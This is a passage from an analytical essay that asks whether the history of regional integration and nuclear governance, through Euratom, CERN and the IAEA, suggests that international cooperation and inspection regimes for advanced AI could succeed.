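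The coal and steel treaty gives some support both to the view that a shared identity causes common institutions and to the view that it results from them. Six years after the war, there was little fellow feeling between the French and German publics, but the leaders were closer. Schuman, the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer and the Italian prime minister Alcide De Gasperi were all Catholic Christian Democrats from borderlands, and could talk to one another in German. A small community therefore existed among the leaders before the institutions did. Public attachment came later and only in part, since many Europeans added a European identity but put their national one first. Börzel and Risse admit that the evidence is still too thin to say which view is right.

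For several decades, most voters tolerated integration without thinking about it much, which scholars call the permissive consensus. That consensus weakened once integration reached money and borders. Neofunctionalists had foreseen that integration would become a public issue, which is partly why Hooghe and Marks called an earlier paper *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* (2005). In practice, the public argument over integration gave opponents something to campaign against. Ruggie and colleagues explain that officials and lobbyists could no longer settle matters discreetly once politicians could win or lose votes over Europe and people noticed that integration made some of them worse off.

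Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after Denmark had won exemptions from the common currency and defence. In 2005, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected a European constitution that their governments had signed. Governments moved most of its contents into a new treaty, which Irish voters rejected in 2008 and approved in 2009. Ireland had less than 1% of the EU's population, but a treaty needs every member's approval. The reforms took effect about five years after governments signed the constitution. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the EU.

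Enlargement made this slower still. Ten countries joined in 2004, most of them poorer than the existing members and recently communist, and every new member brought another parliament or electorate that could refuse a treaty. Ruggie and colleagues argue that in such a mixed group, people are less likely to see a common need and experts are less likely to agree on what to do. Lessons from one field also carry over less easily to another. But enlargement did not always have this effect. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, the year of the Single European Act, when the members shared a clear project and were willing to give up vetoes to finish it.

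The United States and China have no community of this kind, even among their leaders, so post-functionalism predicts that they will not pool decisions on AI. The theory does not rule out reciprocal promises that each side can check, because neither would give the other a vote. Bayer's plan stays mostly within that limit. She would leave human rights and every other contested value out of the founding agreement and start from the one danger all states share, an uncontrolled AI system, which she compares to an alien invasion. Governments would have a veto over the basic standards.

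Some technical work does not require common values. Whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is much the same question in Beijing and in Washington. Other tests would be harder to agree on, because China's rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", while an American executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. Bayer also expects her organisation to take on social goals later through optional agreements. Members would then have to address the values left out at the start, and might well sign different agreements.

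For years, few voters knew what the High Authority did, but an AI body would not stay obscure for that long, since AI is already a subject of party politics in the United States. A treaty there needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually drop it.

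## What happened to regional integration outside Europe

From the late 1950s, governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia set up common markets and regional bodies, several with the European example in mind. Few of these countries were rich or securely democratic. If common tasks and ambitious officials are enough for regional bodies to gain authority, some of these should have developed as the European Community did. None has gone as far, and they stalled at different stages.

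### Central America's common market and its war

In the 1960s the most promising scheme was the Central American Common Market of Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Wionczek (1970), in *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration*, reports that trade among the five grew from $37 million in 1961 to $259 million in 1968. They also shared a development bank, a monetary council, a clearing house for payments and an institute for industrial research.

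The gains from the common market were smaller and less even than the trade figures suggest. The region's economy grew by about 7% a year between 1961 and 1966, but Wionczek cites estimates that the common market accounted for only one percentage point of that. Many new factories merely assembled, bottled or packed imported goods behind a high common tariff, and most of them opened in Guatemala and El Salvador. Honduras and Nicaragua paid more for these products and could not sell their neighbours many more crops.

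Early in 1969 Nicaragua broke the treaty by taxing imports from the other members. It stopped once they had ratified several overdue agreements, including one on the tax breaks they had been using to outbid each other for foreign investors. This roughly fits Schmitter's model, in which a dissatisfied member causes a crisis and the governments resolve it by adopting more common rules.

The next crisis had the opposite effect. According to *Central American Integration* (1970), a review article, some 300,000 Salvadorans had moved to thinly settled Honduras over thirty years. In June 1969 the Honduran government began expelling Salvadoran squatters from land it wanted for its own peasants. Fights broke out at football matches between the two countries, and in mid-July El Salvador's army invaded. The Organization of American States soon imposed an armistice, but Honduras closed its roads to Salvadoran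 goods, and most of the common agencies stopped working. The two countries did not sign a peace treaty until 1980.

Functional spillover did not extend from trade in goods to the movement of people. Wionczek notes that the common bodies never discussed the movement of labour, because governments considered it a political and security problem. He also thinks that the growth the market encouraged, without social reform, worsened tensions in both countries. There was therefore pressure to deal with migration together, but no common body was allowed to do so.

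Political spillover failed too. El Salvador was the largest exporter within the common market, selling $84.7 million of goods to the other members in 1968, and its main road to Nicaragua and Costa Rica ran through Honduras. Its exporters had strong reasons to oppose the invasion of Honduras. But its military government ruled on behalf of large landowners, and the exporters' interests did not restrain it.

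### East Africa began with more than Europe had

Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania founded the East African Community in 1967, but they had already shared a customs union, a currency, a court of appeal, railways and postal services under British rule. The six states that founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 had no comparable set of shared institutions and services. If common services create demand for more integration, East Africa should have been well ahead of Europe.

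The three countries were already moving away from integration when they signed the treaty. Mngomezulu's *Why did regional integration fail in East Africa in the 1970s?* traces this to the years just after independence. In 1965 the three finance ministers announced that each country would have its own currency. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, said the same year that "regional loyalty has sometimes to come second to our national responsibilities". Before the joint university split into three in 1970, Kenya's health minister had asked the World Health Organization for money to open a medical school in Nairobi without consulting the university's authorities.

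Kenya did have an advantage in the East African Community, and many accounts blame the Community's collapse on Kenya's taking most of the benefits. Kenya's share of trade within the Community rose from 63% in 1968 to 77% in 1974, while Uganda's fell from 26% to 6%. These figures imply that Tanzania's share also rose, from 11% to 17%, so only Uganda's fell. Idi Amin probably did more to cause these changes than the common market did. He seized power in Uganda in 1971 and the next year expelled the Asian minority that ran much of the country's commerce.

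The three presidents formed the East African Community's highest authority, but they stopped meeting because Nyerere refused to meet Amin. Brookings' *Headwinds toward East African regional integration* treats this as a much bigger problem than the gap between Kenya's market economy and Tanzania's socialism. In early 1977 the joint airline stopped flying after a quarrel over money. Tanzania closed its border with Kenya and impounded Kenyan trucks and aircraft. In June Kenya recalled its citizens from the Community's offices in Tanzania, officially because the finance ministers could not agree where to meet to discuss the budget. The three governments dissolved the Community that year.

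Spillover failed here because the common services had not created groups able to defend them. The East African Community's *The Treaty* (1999), which revived the organisation, gives a similar explanation. It attributes the collapse to weak political will, unequal benefits, poor remedies for that inequality, and too little participation by business and civil society. The last reason is close to Haas's condition of pluralism, though in 1999 such language also pleased foreign donors. The treaty also lists four bodies that survived the 1977 collapse: a development bank, a civil aviation academy, a school of librarianship and a council of universities. They operated for over twenty years without drawing the governments back together, much as Schmitter's idea of encapsulation would predict.

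The revived East African Community (EAC) has grown to eight members, but Muinde (2025), in *Why EAC's vision of full economic integration remains a pipe dream*, asks whether it is back where it was in 1977, when the original Community collapsed.

### An Andean court on the European model

The Latin American Free Trade Association, a larger scheme, stalled sooner. Seven countries formed it in 1960, and four more joined later. In 1967 the region's presidents promised a common market by 1985, but two years later the members moved even their deadline for free trade from 1973 to 1980 and lowered their yearly tariff cuts from 8% to 2.9%. Wionczek explains that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico could still build industries for their home markets and did not depend enough on their neighbours to make concessions to them.

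Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru started the Andean Pact in 1969 and adopted strict common rules for foreign investors. Chile left in 1976 because its military government wanted to attract investors on easier terms. The pact's court, modelled on the European Court of Justice, opened in 1984 and can issue rulings that bind members, but most of its rulings have concerned patents and trademarks.

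In this case the governments created common authority early, but few businesses used it, so the demand that should have enlarged it was missing. Some businesses actively opposed integration. Venezuelan manufacturers, who made large profits under the protection of high tariffs, warned that cheap goods from neighbouring countries would be a national disaster, and their government stayed out until 1973. Organised interests can press a government as hard against integration as for it, which complicates the expectation that AI companies will favour common rules.

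### Southeast Asia and West Africa

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. They wanted to keep the peace among themselves and stop meddling in one another's affairs, so they decided by consensus and gave the secretariat little power. ASEAN has since taken on trade, human rights and regular talks with outside powers, but its members still delegate very little authority to it, a pattern Schmitter called spill-around.

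ASEAN's founders never meant to give it much authority, and they have not gone to war with one another, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. But when Thailand fought Cambodia, a member since 1999, over their border in July 2025, no common body could order them to stop. Malaysia, then ASEAN's chair, hosted the ceasefire talks while the United States threatened to hold up trade deals, but fighting resumed in December.

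The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is the most surprising case. Fifteen or so governments founded it in 1975 to promote trade, but trade among them stayed low, at least in official statistics. Yet it acquired real authority in security. It sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990, adopted rules against coups in 2001, and sent troops to the Gambia in 2017 to make the president step down after he lost an election. Hoffmann would have expected governments to resist giving it this authority. The pressure came from civil wars that sent refugees and rebels across borders rather than from the needs of the common market, so this was not quite spillover.

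After soldiers took power in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened to invade. Niger formed an alliance with Mali and Burkina Faso, whose rulers had also come to power in coups. The three announced on 28 January 2024 that they would leave ECOWAS (allAfrica, *Afrique de l'Ouest*, 2026) and left a year later (allAfrica, *West Africa*, 2026). In September 2026 their foreign ministers confirmed the decision and pointed to the alliance's own joint force, bank and planned parliament (*AES-Cédéao : le Burkina, le Mali et le Niger confirment leur retrait*, 2026). The alliance and ECOWAS held their first ministerial talks in Dakar on 17 October. Olugbode (2026) reports in *West Africa* that they agreed to set up working groups but named no date for another meeting.

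ECOWAS had gained authority without gaining the loyalty of the governments it might have to discipline. When Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left, they kept the currency they share with five neighbours, so they were evidently willing to cooperate on money, but they rejected a body that claimed to judge whether they should be in power. An AI agency that could punish governments would need to give them some reason to stay, while one that could only publish tests would run little risk of driving them out.

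### Trade and authority, region by region

Five cases may not be representative, so it helps to compare whole regions. Many theories of integration, including Haas's, predict that countries that trade heavily with one another will build stronger common institutions. Börzel and Risse tested this prediction using data on the world's main regions. They measured how much of each region's trade stayed inside it, counted its regional organisations, and took scores from an existing dataset for how much pooling and delegation each organisation's rules allowed in 2010. The two scores add up to a maximum of 2, and not even the EU scored above 1.

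| Region | Trade within the region | Regional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | High | Strong |
| North America | High | Weak |
| East Asia | High | Weak |
| Latin America | Low | Strong |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Low | Strong |
| Southeast Asia | Medium | Medium |
| Middle East and South Asia | Low | Weak, apart from the Arab League |

Heavy trade and strong regional institutions occur together only in Europe. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan trade a great deal with one another but have almost no formal institutions of their own. ECOWAS, the East African Community and the Andean Community all gained authority in the two decades before the study, although trade among their members had not risen beforehand.

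The pattern damages the older theories a little less than it seems to. Southeast Asia, the Middle East and South Asia roughly fit them, and Börzel and Risse plotted the data without running a statistical test. A reviewer also objected that much African trade crosses borders unrecorded. Börzel and Risse reply that, if so, common institutions should have brought this trade into the official figures over time, which has not happened.

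More seriously, the scores measure what an organisation's rules allow, and members may ignore the rules. The Arab League has a high score partly because it can take some decisions by majority, but members who vote against a decision need not follow it. ECOWAS was among the highest scorers in 2010 and lost three members in 2025. Real authority in Africa and Latin America may therefore be weaker than the scores indicate, which would bring those regions closer to what Haas expected. This would not explain North America and East Asia, where trade is heavy but even the written rules give regional organisations little authority.

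### Security, survival, identity and copying

Börzel and Risse sketch an alternative theory with three parts. The first adds to the reasons why governments want regional institutions. Poor countries may bargain better with rich ones as a group, or find it easier to reassure foreign donors and investors. Neighbours may need to contain civil wars and refugee flows. Rulers may also want help staying in power, which a regional organisation can give both to dictators and to new democratic governments that fear a coup.

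The second part of the argument, on identity, is that these needs produce strong institutions only where leaders describe their countries as a community and the public responds. African leaders appealed to a shared colonial past and called for African solutions to African problems. China, Japan and South Korea still quarrel over wartime history, which might explain why their extensive trade and many security worries have led to so little integration.

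Third, other regions have copied European institutions. More than ten courts are modelled on the European Court of Justice, and even authoritarian regions have set up regional parliaments. The Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union borrowed much of the EU's design while presenting itself as an alternative to it. Governments adapt the institutions they copy and often leave out the authority that made the originals effective.

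The theory explains ECOWAS better than trade does, and it fits the Coal and Steel Community, which was largely a way for neighbouring states to live safely beside West Germany. But Börzel and Risse say that it is only a sketch and that they tested no specific hypotheses. The theory's account of identity seems weakest. They find talk of a common identity in almost every regional project, including many weak ones, so its presence predicts little about a project's strength. In East Asia, they infer that its absence matters from the lack of institutions, which is what they are trying to explain.

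If they are right, American and Chinese dependence on each other's chips, minerals and customers will not in itself lead to common authority over AI. A common danger might, and so might governments' wish to stay in power, since most would like to keep tools for cyberattacks and propaganda away from their opponents. But an agreement based on that wish would not necessarily limit the training of dangerous models. Their point about copying is also relevant to anyone designing an AI agency, because its charter could provide for a council, inspectors and a court even if its members never let the inspectors in.

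### A leader who pays

Walter Mattli kept trade in the explanation but denied that it was enough. In *Explaining regional integration*, Mattli (1999) asks why so many attempts have failed while a few succeeded. On the demand side, companies that would profit from a larger market press for common rules. On the supply side, governments must be willing to provide those rules, and he thought they usually were only when their economies were in trouble. Governments also need an uncontested leader. This is a state that the others will follow when they cannot agree on a rule, and that can afford to compensate those who lose. Germany came to fill this role in the European Community.

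Suppose a common market is worth 12 to Kenya but costs Uganda 3 and Tanzania 2. Together they gain 7, but Uganda and Tanzania would be better off outside. If Kenya pays Uganda 3.5 and Tanzania 2.5, it still gains 6 and the others gain 0.5 each, so all three have a reason to stay. The actual East African Community had a development bank that favoured the two poorer members, but the sums were too small to settle the dispute over how the gains were shared.

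Mattli's account also fits Latin America, where Argentina, Brazil and Mexico could have paid but saw no need to. In ECOWAS, by contrast, Nigeria supplied much of the money and most of the troops, but there was little demand from business. North America fits less well, because it has heavy trade and an obvious leader. The United States did not want to bind itself, and a state that can afford to pay for the others is often strong enough not to need them. The need for a leader also explains the survival of European integration better than its start, since West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed the coal and steel treaty.

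No agreement between the United States and China could have an uncontested leader. A coalition of American allies could have one if Washington were willing to reward countries that accept common limits, for example with chips or its best models, and to follow the limits itself. Several middle powers might accept being bound, but none is an obvious leader, and the $125 billion a year that Leicht estimates for a competitive laboratory would be a very large sum for a leading state to cover.

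### Do the failures confirm the theory?

Haas considered Latin America's difficulties something his theory had correctly predicted. His defenders can say the same of most cases in this section, since Central America and East Africa lacked the industrial economies and free interest groups that the theory requires.

This argument is legitimate, but it supports the theory less than it seems to. Suppose a union without the right conditions has a 95% chance of failing if the theory is right, and a 90% chance if a sceptic is right that integration nearly always fails. Each failure then favours the theory by only 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Five failures favour it by about 1.3 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

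The defence also makes the early neofunctionalists look more cautious than they were. De Lombaerde, Söderbaum and colleagues (2010) judge in *The Problem of Comparison in Comparative Regionalism* that these theorists expected too much too quickly, underestimated how nationalist and hostile to pluralism many governments were, and paid little attention to outside forces.

Cases that met the conditions and still did not integrate are more informative. Börzel and Risse ask why the United States and Europe, rich democracies with enormous trade, never built an economic counterpart to NATO and shelved even a plan for a trade and investment partnership. The European Free Trade Association, which Britain set up in 1960, never gained much authority, even though most of its seven members were prosperous democracies. Five of them eventually left to join the European Community.

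A defender could answer that the British scheme gave its institutions almost no powers, and that Haas and Schmitter had listed a union's initial powers among their conditions. This is a fair defence, but it also counts against the most cautious AI proposals. A body that starts with voluntary tests and no power to decide anything lacks this condition by design, even if all its members are friendly democracies. For those who accept the defence, the failures outside Europe give little reason to doubt a partnership of Canada, Germany and Japan, provided it has some authority from the beginning. The same failures are considerable evidence against relying on spillover between the United States and China.

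### Why the world is not a region

Nye defined a region as a limited number of states linked by geography and mutual dependence. An AI agreement between the United States and China would join states linked by mutual dependence but not by geography. Much of what pushed neighbouring states towards common institutions, such as refugees or rebels based across the border, has no close equivalent in AI, although a stolen model can be moved across any border.

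West African governments cooperated partly to impress outside donors, and Latin American ones partly to bargain with the United States. A worldwide agreement would have no outsiders to provide such motives, but it would also have none to lure its members away. The three Sahel governments, by contrast, turned to Russia for weapons and soldiers as they broke with their neighbours.

There are also fewer independent cases of regional integration than there are regional organisations. If governments in the Andes and East Africa copied European institutions, their results do not independently test whether such institutions grow on their own. De Lombaerde and colleagues suggest comparing regions at similar stages instead of in the same year. The European Economic Community had its empty chair crisis in its eighth year, war broke out in Central America eleven years after the region's first common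 market treaty, and the East African Community broke up in its tenth year. All three met a severe political crisis at about the same age, but in Europe the other five members kept the institutions running until France came back.

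## What happened when the method was tried on nuclear technology

The six founding members also had a failure of their own, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). They signed its treaty in March 1957, alongside the one for the common market. The two Communities had the same members, court and parliamentary assembly, and both had American support. But Euratom dealt with a technology that governments valued for bombs as well as electricity, so it comes close to a controlled test of whether Haas's mechanism works where security is at stake.

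### Why the planners expected more from the atom

After French deputies rejected the European army in 1954, Monnet resigned from the High Authority and looked for a subject that would restart integration. According to *A European Atomic Energy Community* (Deschamps, 1997), he chose atomic energy partly because it lay entirely in the public sector. He also hoped for American money and technology and wanted to stop West Germany from building a nuclear industry outside a European framework.

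Nuclear energy also seemed to have no established interests that would resist integration. The coal and steel cartels had survived the war and obstructed the High Authority, but *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) reports that the negotiators saw nuclear energy as "virgin territory". They thought it might change industry as much as steam had. In 1957 three experts, known as the "three wise men", proposed that the six countries build nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 15 million kilowatts within ten years. The Suez crisis had just interrupted Europe's oil supply, and CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* notes that the experts expected energy imports to double or even triple.

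Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, finds that in early 1956 governments expected to create Euratom within months but the common market only over many years. Washington feared that linking the two would cause Euratom to fail. West Germany insisted on the link because it wanted the common market, and many of its ministers and industrialists regarded Euratom as French state planning.

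These origins look only partly like spillover. In December 1954 the Coal and Steel Community's assembly asked for powers over transport, gas, electricity and atomic energy, since all of them affected competition in coal and steel. But steel production did not depend on a common reactor programme, and the push for one came mainly from Monnet's circle and French officials.

### A strong treaty with a military exception

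On paper, Euratom's powers went further than the High Authority's, because Euratom owned special fissile materials while the High Authority had never owned any coal. The table draws on the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

| Field | Euratom's power | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | An agency has first option on the ore and nuclear fuel that members produce, and it alone may sign supply contracts | Users may buy abroad if the agency cannot deliver in reasonable time or at a reasonable price |
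| Ownership | The Community owns all plutonium and enriched uranium that is subject to inspection | Whoever properly holds the material may use it without limit, within the treaty's rules |
| Inspection | Inspectors may at all times see any place, record or person concerned with the materials; if someone refuses, the president of the court decides within three days | Materials in special processing for defence, or stored at a military site |

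A company that broke the inspection rules could lose its fuel or have to accept an outside administrator for up to four months.

France made the military exception a condition of joining. Deschamps explains in *Euratom and France's military plans* that the heads of the French atomic energy commission at first feared having to share their technical lead. They became more willing when they saw that partners might pay for part of France's civil programme, which would free French money for weapons.

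West Germany had given up the right to make nuclear weapons in 1954, and it wanted the same inspections for everyone. In 1956 Spaak proposed that no member test a bomb for five years, after which Euratom would vote on whether members could make nuclear weapons. A French record published by CVCE shows officials discussing a pause of three or four years, after which France would recover its freedom without asking anyone. The pause would have delayed France little because, as Skogmar points out, France could not have had a weapon ready sooner. In January 1957 Adenauer conceded in order to save the common market, and Euratom's inspectors had to stay out of defence facilities. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

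Through Euratom, France could see all of West Germany's nuclear industry, but it could keep anything it called military hidden from West Germany. This was the kind of package deal Haas admired, and it got both the Euratom and EEC treaties signed. But it left the most important part of the Community's largest nuclear programme outside Euratom's control.

France also wanted a common plant for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Such a plant can make fuel for reactors or for bombs. The United States then offered enriched uranium at its own domestic prices, and the other five countries saw no reason to pay for a plant. France built its own plant at Pierrelatte, and it started up in 1967. The United States, the security guarantor, had pressed hard for Euratom, but its offer removed one of the strongest practical reasons for having it.

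### How the programme came apart

Euratom's first five-year research budget was 215 million units of account, each worth a dollar. According to Guzzetti, this was less than a quarter of what the members spent on the same research at home. The High Authority could levy a charge on coal and steel producers, but Euratom depended on contributions that governments approved every year.

In 1961 Euratom's president, Étienne Hirsch, a Frenchman and a disciple of Monnet, asked de Gaulle for information that the treaty required France to give inspectors. De Gaulle refused to discuss national defence with anyone, least of all Euratom. When Hirsch cited the treaty, de Gaulle replied, "I didn't make this Treaty." Hirsch lost his post in January 1962. In Guzzetti's view, the affair established the rule that important decisions in Euratom needed unanimity, four years before the Luxembourg Compromise.

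The members also disagreed about which type of reactor to build. The French design burned natural uranium, which France could mine itself, and produced plutonium, which France needed for bombs. American designs needed enriched uranium but were the cheapest on the market. When ministers met in May 1965 to revise the budget, France accused Euratom of scattering its money and giving in to American industry. West Germany wanted companies to take the lead, and Italy and the Benelux countries wanted American reactors built quickly. The following year, Euratom's officials declared that neither type had a decisive advantage.

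Euratom's smaller members saw little point in paying for research that would mostly help French and German industry. Italy, which paid 23% of the budget, and the Benelux countries demanded a "fair return", meaning contracts and laboratories worth about as much as they contributed. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* attributes the division of Euratom's research centre among four countries to this principle. Because Euratom dealt with a single industry, its members had much less to trade with one another than they did in the common market.

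Euratom's largest project was Orgel, a new type of reactor developed at Ispra in northern Italy. Euratom did not present it to industry until October 1965, after companies had invested in other designs. Two years later it asked for bids to design a prototype, and only the consortium that had built the experimental version replied. Ministers dropped Orgel in 1969.

By 1968 the six had nuclear power stations with a capacity of 2.2 million kilowatts, about 15% of the wise men's target. Oil had become cheap and plentiful, which made nuclear power less urgent. But governments were still interested in nuclear research. Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968) put their spending on it at about $800 million a year. Euratom's second five-year programme came to about $86 million a year, roughly a ninth as much. When the programme ended in 1967, ministers could agree only on a budget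 for one more year, according to CVCE. From 1969 each member could choose which additional projects to pay for.

The supply monopoly also failed. New uranium deposits ended the shortage that had justified it, and governments never really accepted it. The US *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* describes a dispute in which France claimed the right to make its own atomic agreements with other countries and Euratom disputed that right. The United States was willing to supply a French reactor either way, but told France and Euratom to settle the question first.

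Meanwhile, the same six governments abolished the last customs duties among themselves in July 1968, eighteen months ahead of schedule. Security explains only part of the difference between the customs union and Euratom. It accounts for the military exception, Hirsch's removal, and much of France's attachment to its own reactors, but cheap oil and fair return would probably have damaged a purely civil Euratom as well.

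### Why inspection and CERN lasted

Euratom kept its inspection role through all this. Skogmar concludes that in the long run Euratom served mainly to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States let Euratom check American-supplied materials itself, which it allowed nobody else to do. The European Commission (2025) announced a new safeguards regulation from July 2025 because changes in technology had made the 2005 rules less effective.

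Each of the main parties gained from inspection itself, and none needed it to lead to anything else. West Germany's neighbours could watch its nuclear activities, West Germany got fuel and technology, and the United States could see where its uranium went. Euratom's fusion research also did well, partly because a working reactor was so far off that there was no industry to fight over.

CERN succeeded for similar reasons. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 made American secrecy less useful, and in June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi told a UNESCO conference in Florence that his country would help revive European science. European physicists responded with plans for a particle accelerator that no single country could easily afford. They did not propose a reactor, because governments would probably never have agreed on one.

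France ratified CERN's convention soon after rejecting the European army. The convention's supporters in parliament said that it had nothing to do with European unity or atomic bombs and was "simply the construction of an important laboratory". This was a little disingenuous, since scientists also took advantage of governments' interest in possible military uses, as Guzzetti notes. But the convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so members had few secrets to protect from one another. Politics has still affected CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A CERN for AI that built the strongest models could hardly publish everything, so it would lose much of the protection that openness gives CERN.

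### The plans of 1946

While the United States was the only country with the bomb, it had proposed something far more ambitious than Euratom. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, published a plan drafted by a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run only less dangerous facilities, under licence.

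The panel thought inspection alone would fail because, if every country could have its own enrichment plant, inspectors would have to work out which countries secretly meant to make bombs. If only the authority could have such plants, the discovery of any other would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would know that other governments could seize the plants on theirs. The plan resembles Mitrany's functionalism in having experts run a service for everyone, but it applied that approach to the most sensitive field there was.

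Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations in June, added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no prospect of passing the Security Council.

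The order of steps mattered so much because either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed without any way to inspect the Soviet Union, a closed country. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and probably would not have accepted any plan that stopped it.

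The failure strongly supports Hoffmann's view of vital interests. It is weaker evidence against gradual integration, because the Americans asked for the final step first. The next attempt began with a much smaller step.

### How the atomic energy agency gained its powers

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with both superpowers as members. Its main job was to promote peaceful nuclear energy. It could inspect only the projects it helped and those that governments chose to submit, and its first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. Its inspectors now do far more, and in 2024 they carried out over 3,000 inspections in a system covering 190 states, according to IAEA (2025).

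| Period | What prompted the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–68 | More countries were buying reactors, and the Soviet Union stopped opposing inspection | The rules came to cover large reactors, then plants that reprocess or make fuel |
| 1968–72 | The superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with West Germany much in mind | Members without such weapons had to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
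| 1974–78 | India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied | The main exporters agreed on common conditions for sales, outside the IAEA |
| 1991–97 | Inspectors found Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War, and North Korea's declarations proved false | A new protocol let inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear material |

The first change looks most like functional spillover. Inspecting a reactor achieves little if its owner can send the used fuel to an uninspected plant and extract the plutonium. But this link had been obvious for years, and the rules began to expand only after the Soviet government changed its position. There was little political spillover. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets, and they helped persuade governments to limit routine inspections to agreed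 points in each plant.

Shocks and the interests of the superpowers therefore seem to explain when the IAEA gained authority. Its earlier technical work helped because, after 1991, governments could strengthen an inspectorate that already had trained staff and thirty years of records, which was much quicker than creating one. This is a benefit of starting early, though a smaller one than Haas promised.

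The authority also did not extend to the countries with the most weapons. The 1968 treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep theirs. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but each of the five has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to missile inspections in a 1987 treaty, they sent their own inspectors. A government can also shut the IAEA out, as North Korea did. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

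### Whether the nuclear record applies to AI

The nuclear record gives good evidence that rivals can agree to inspect other countries and some evidence that they will inspect each other, but almost no support for common ownership or a common supplier. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on bodies such as CERN and the IAEA, suggests asking which of their functions AI needs instead of which body to copy. Inspection is the function most worth borrowing, but it depends on some properties of nuclear materials that AI lacks.

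Nuclear inspection is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors weigh the plutonium that enters and leaves a plant and look for a difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Advanced chips are physical objects too, few companies make them, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. But a trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and no inventory would show a loss.

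The computing power needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling. If better methods halve it each year, a developer needs one thirty-second as much after five years, and a limit set at the start no longer prevents anyone from reaching that ability. The equivalent for plutonium would be a bomb that needed 8 kilograms in one year and a quarter of a kilogram five years later.

The effect of ownership is less straightforward. In the 1950s governments or their agencies ran most nuclear programmes, so the people who signed an agreement also controlled the plants. An AI agreement would have to bind private companies, which know more about the technology than most officials do. But public ownership did little to help Euratom, although it had attracted Monnet. French atomic officials defended their programme as stubbornly as any cartel would have, and Euratom had little contact with the industries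 that would build the power stations or the utilities that would buy them.

Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. A plant can make either, but inspectors can measure which it is making. No similar measurement can separate the civil and military uses of an AI model that serves both hospitals and armies. If an AI treaty copied Euratom's military exception, a government could exempt its most capable model by giving it to the armed forces, even while the developer kept selling it to everyone else.

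AI also changes much faster than the institutions meant to govern it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that central bodies are slow to create and can be slow to adapt. One of their examples is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. They expect particular difficulty when a few states have much more at stake than others or when companies know more than governments. Both conditions hold for AI.

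Nuclear technology developed slowly enough for governments to correct some of their mistakes. Iraq worked on its secret programme for about a decade without completing a bomb, and governments then took six years to agree on better inspections. If a hidden AI project succeeded in months, governments might not get the chance to revise the rules.

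## Whether AI cooperation has spread from technical to security matters

Governments have cooperated on the risks of advanced AI since November 2023, giving three years of evidence on whether such cooperation spreads. Haas would expect common bodies to be gaining tasks and authority, eventually over security too, whereas Hoffmann would expect cooperation to stall near the decisions that governments regard as vital. Both predictions assume people can tell the technical part of AI from the strategic part.

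### Two kinds of AI, or one

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the old distinction between high and low politics to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across many fields. Companies sell Low-AGI to the public, and regulators, customers and journalists can see a fair amount of what it does. High-AGI belongs to the state, which develops it in secret for intelligence work and war.

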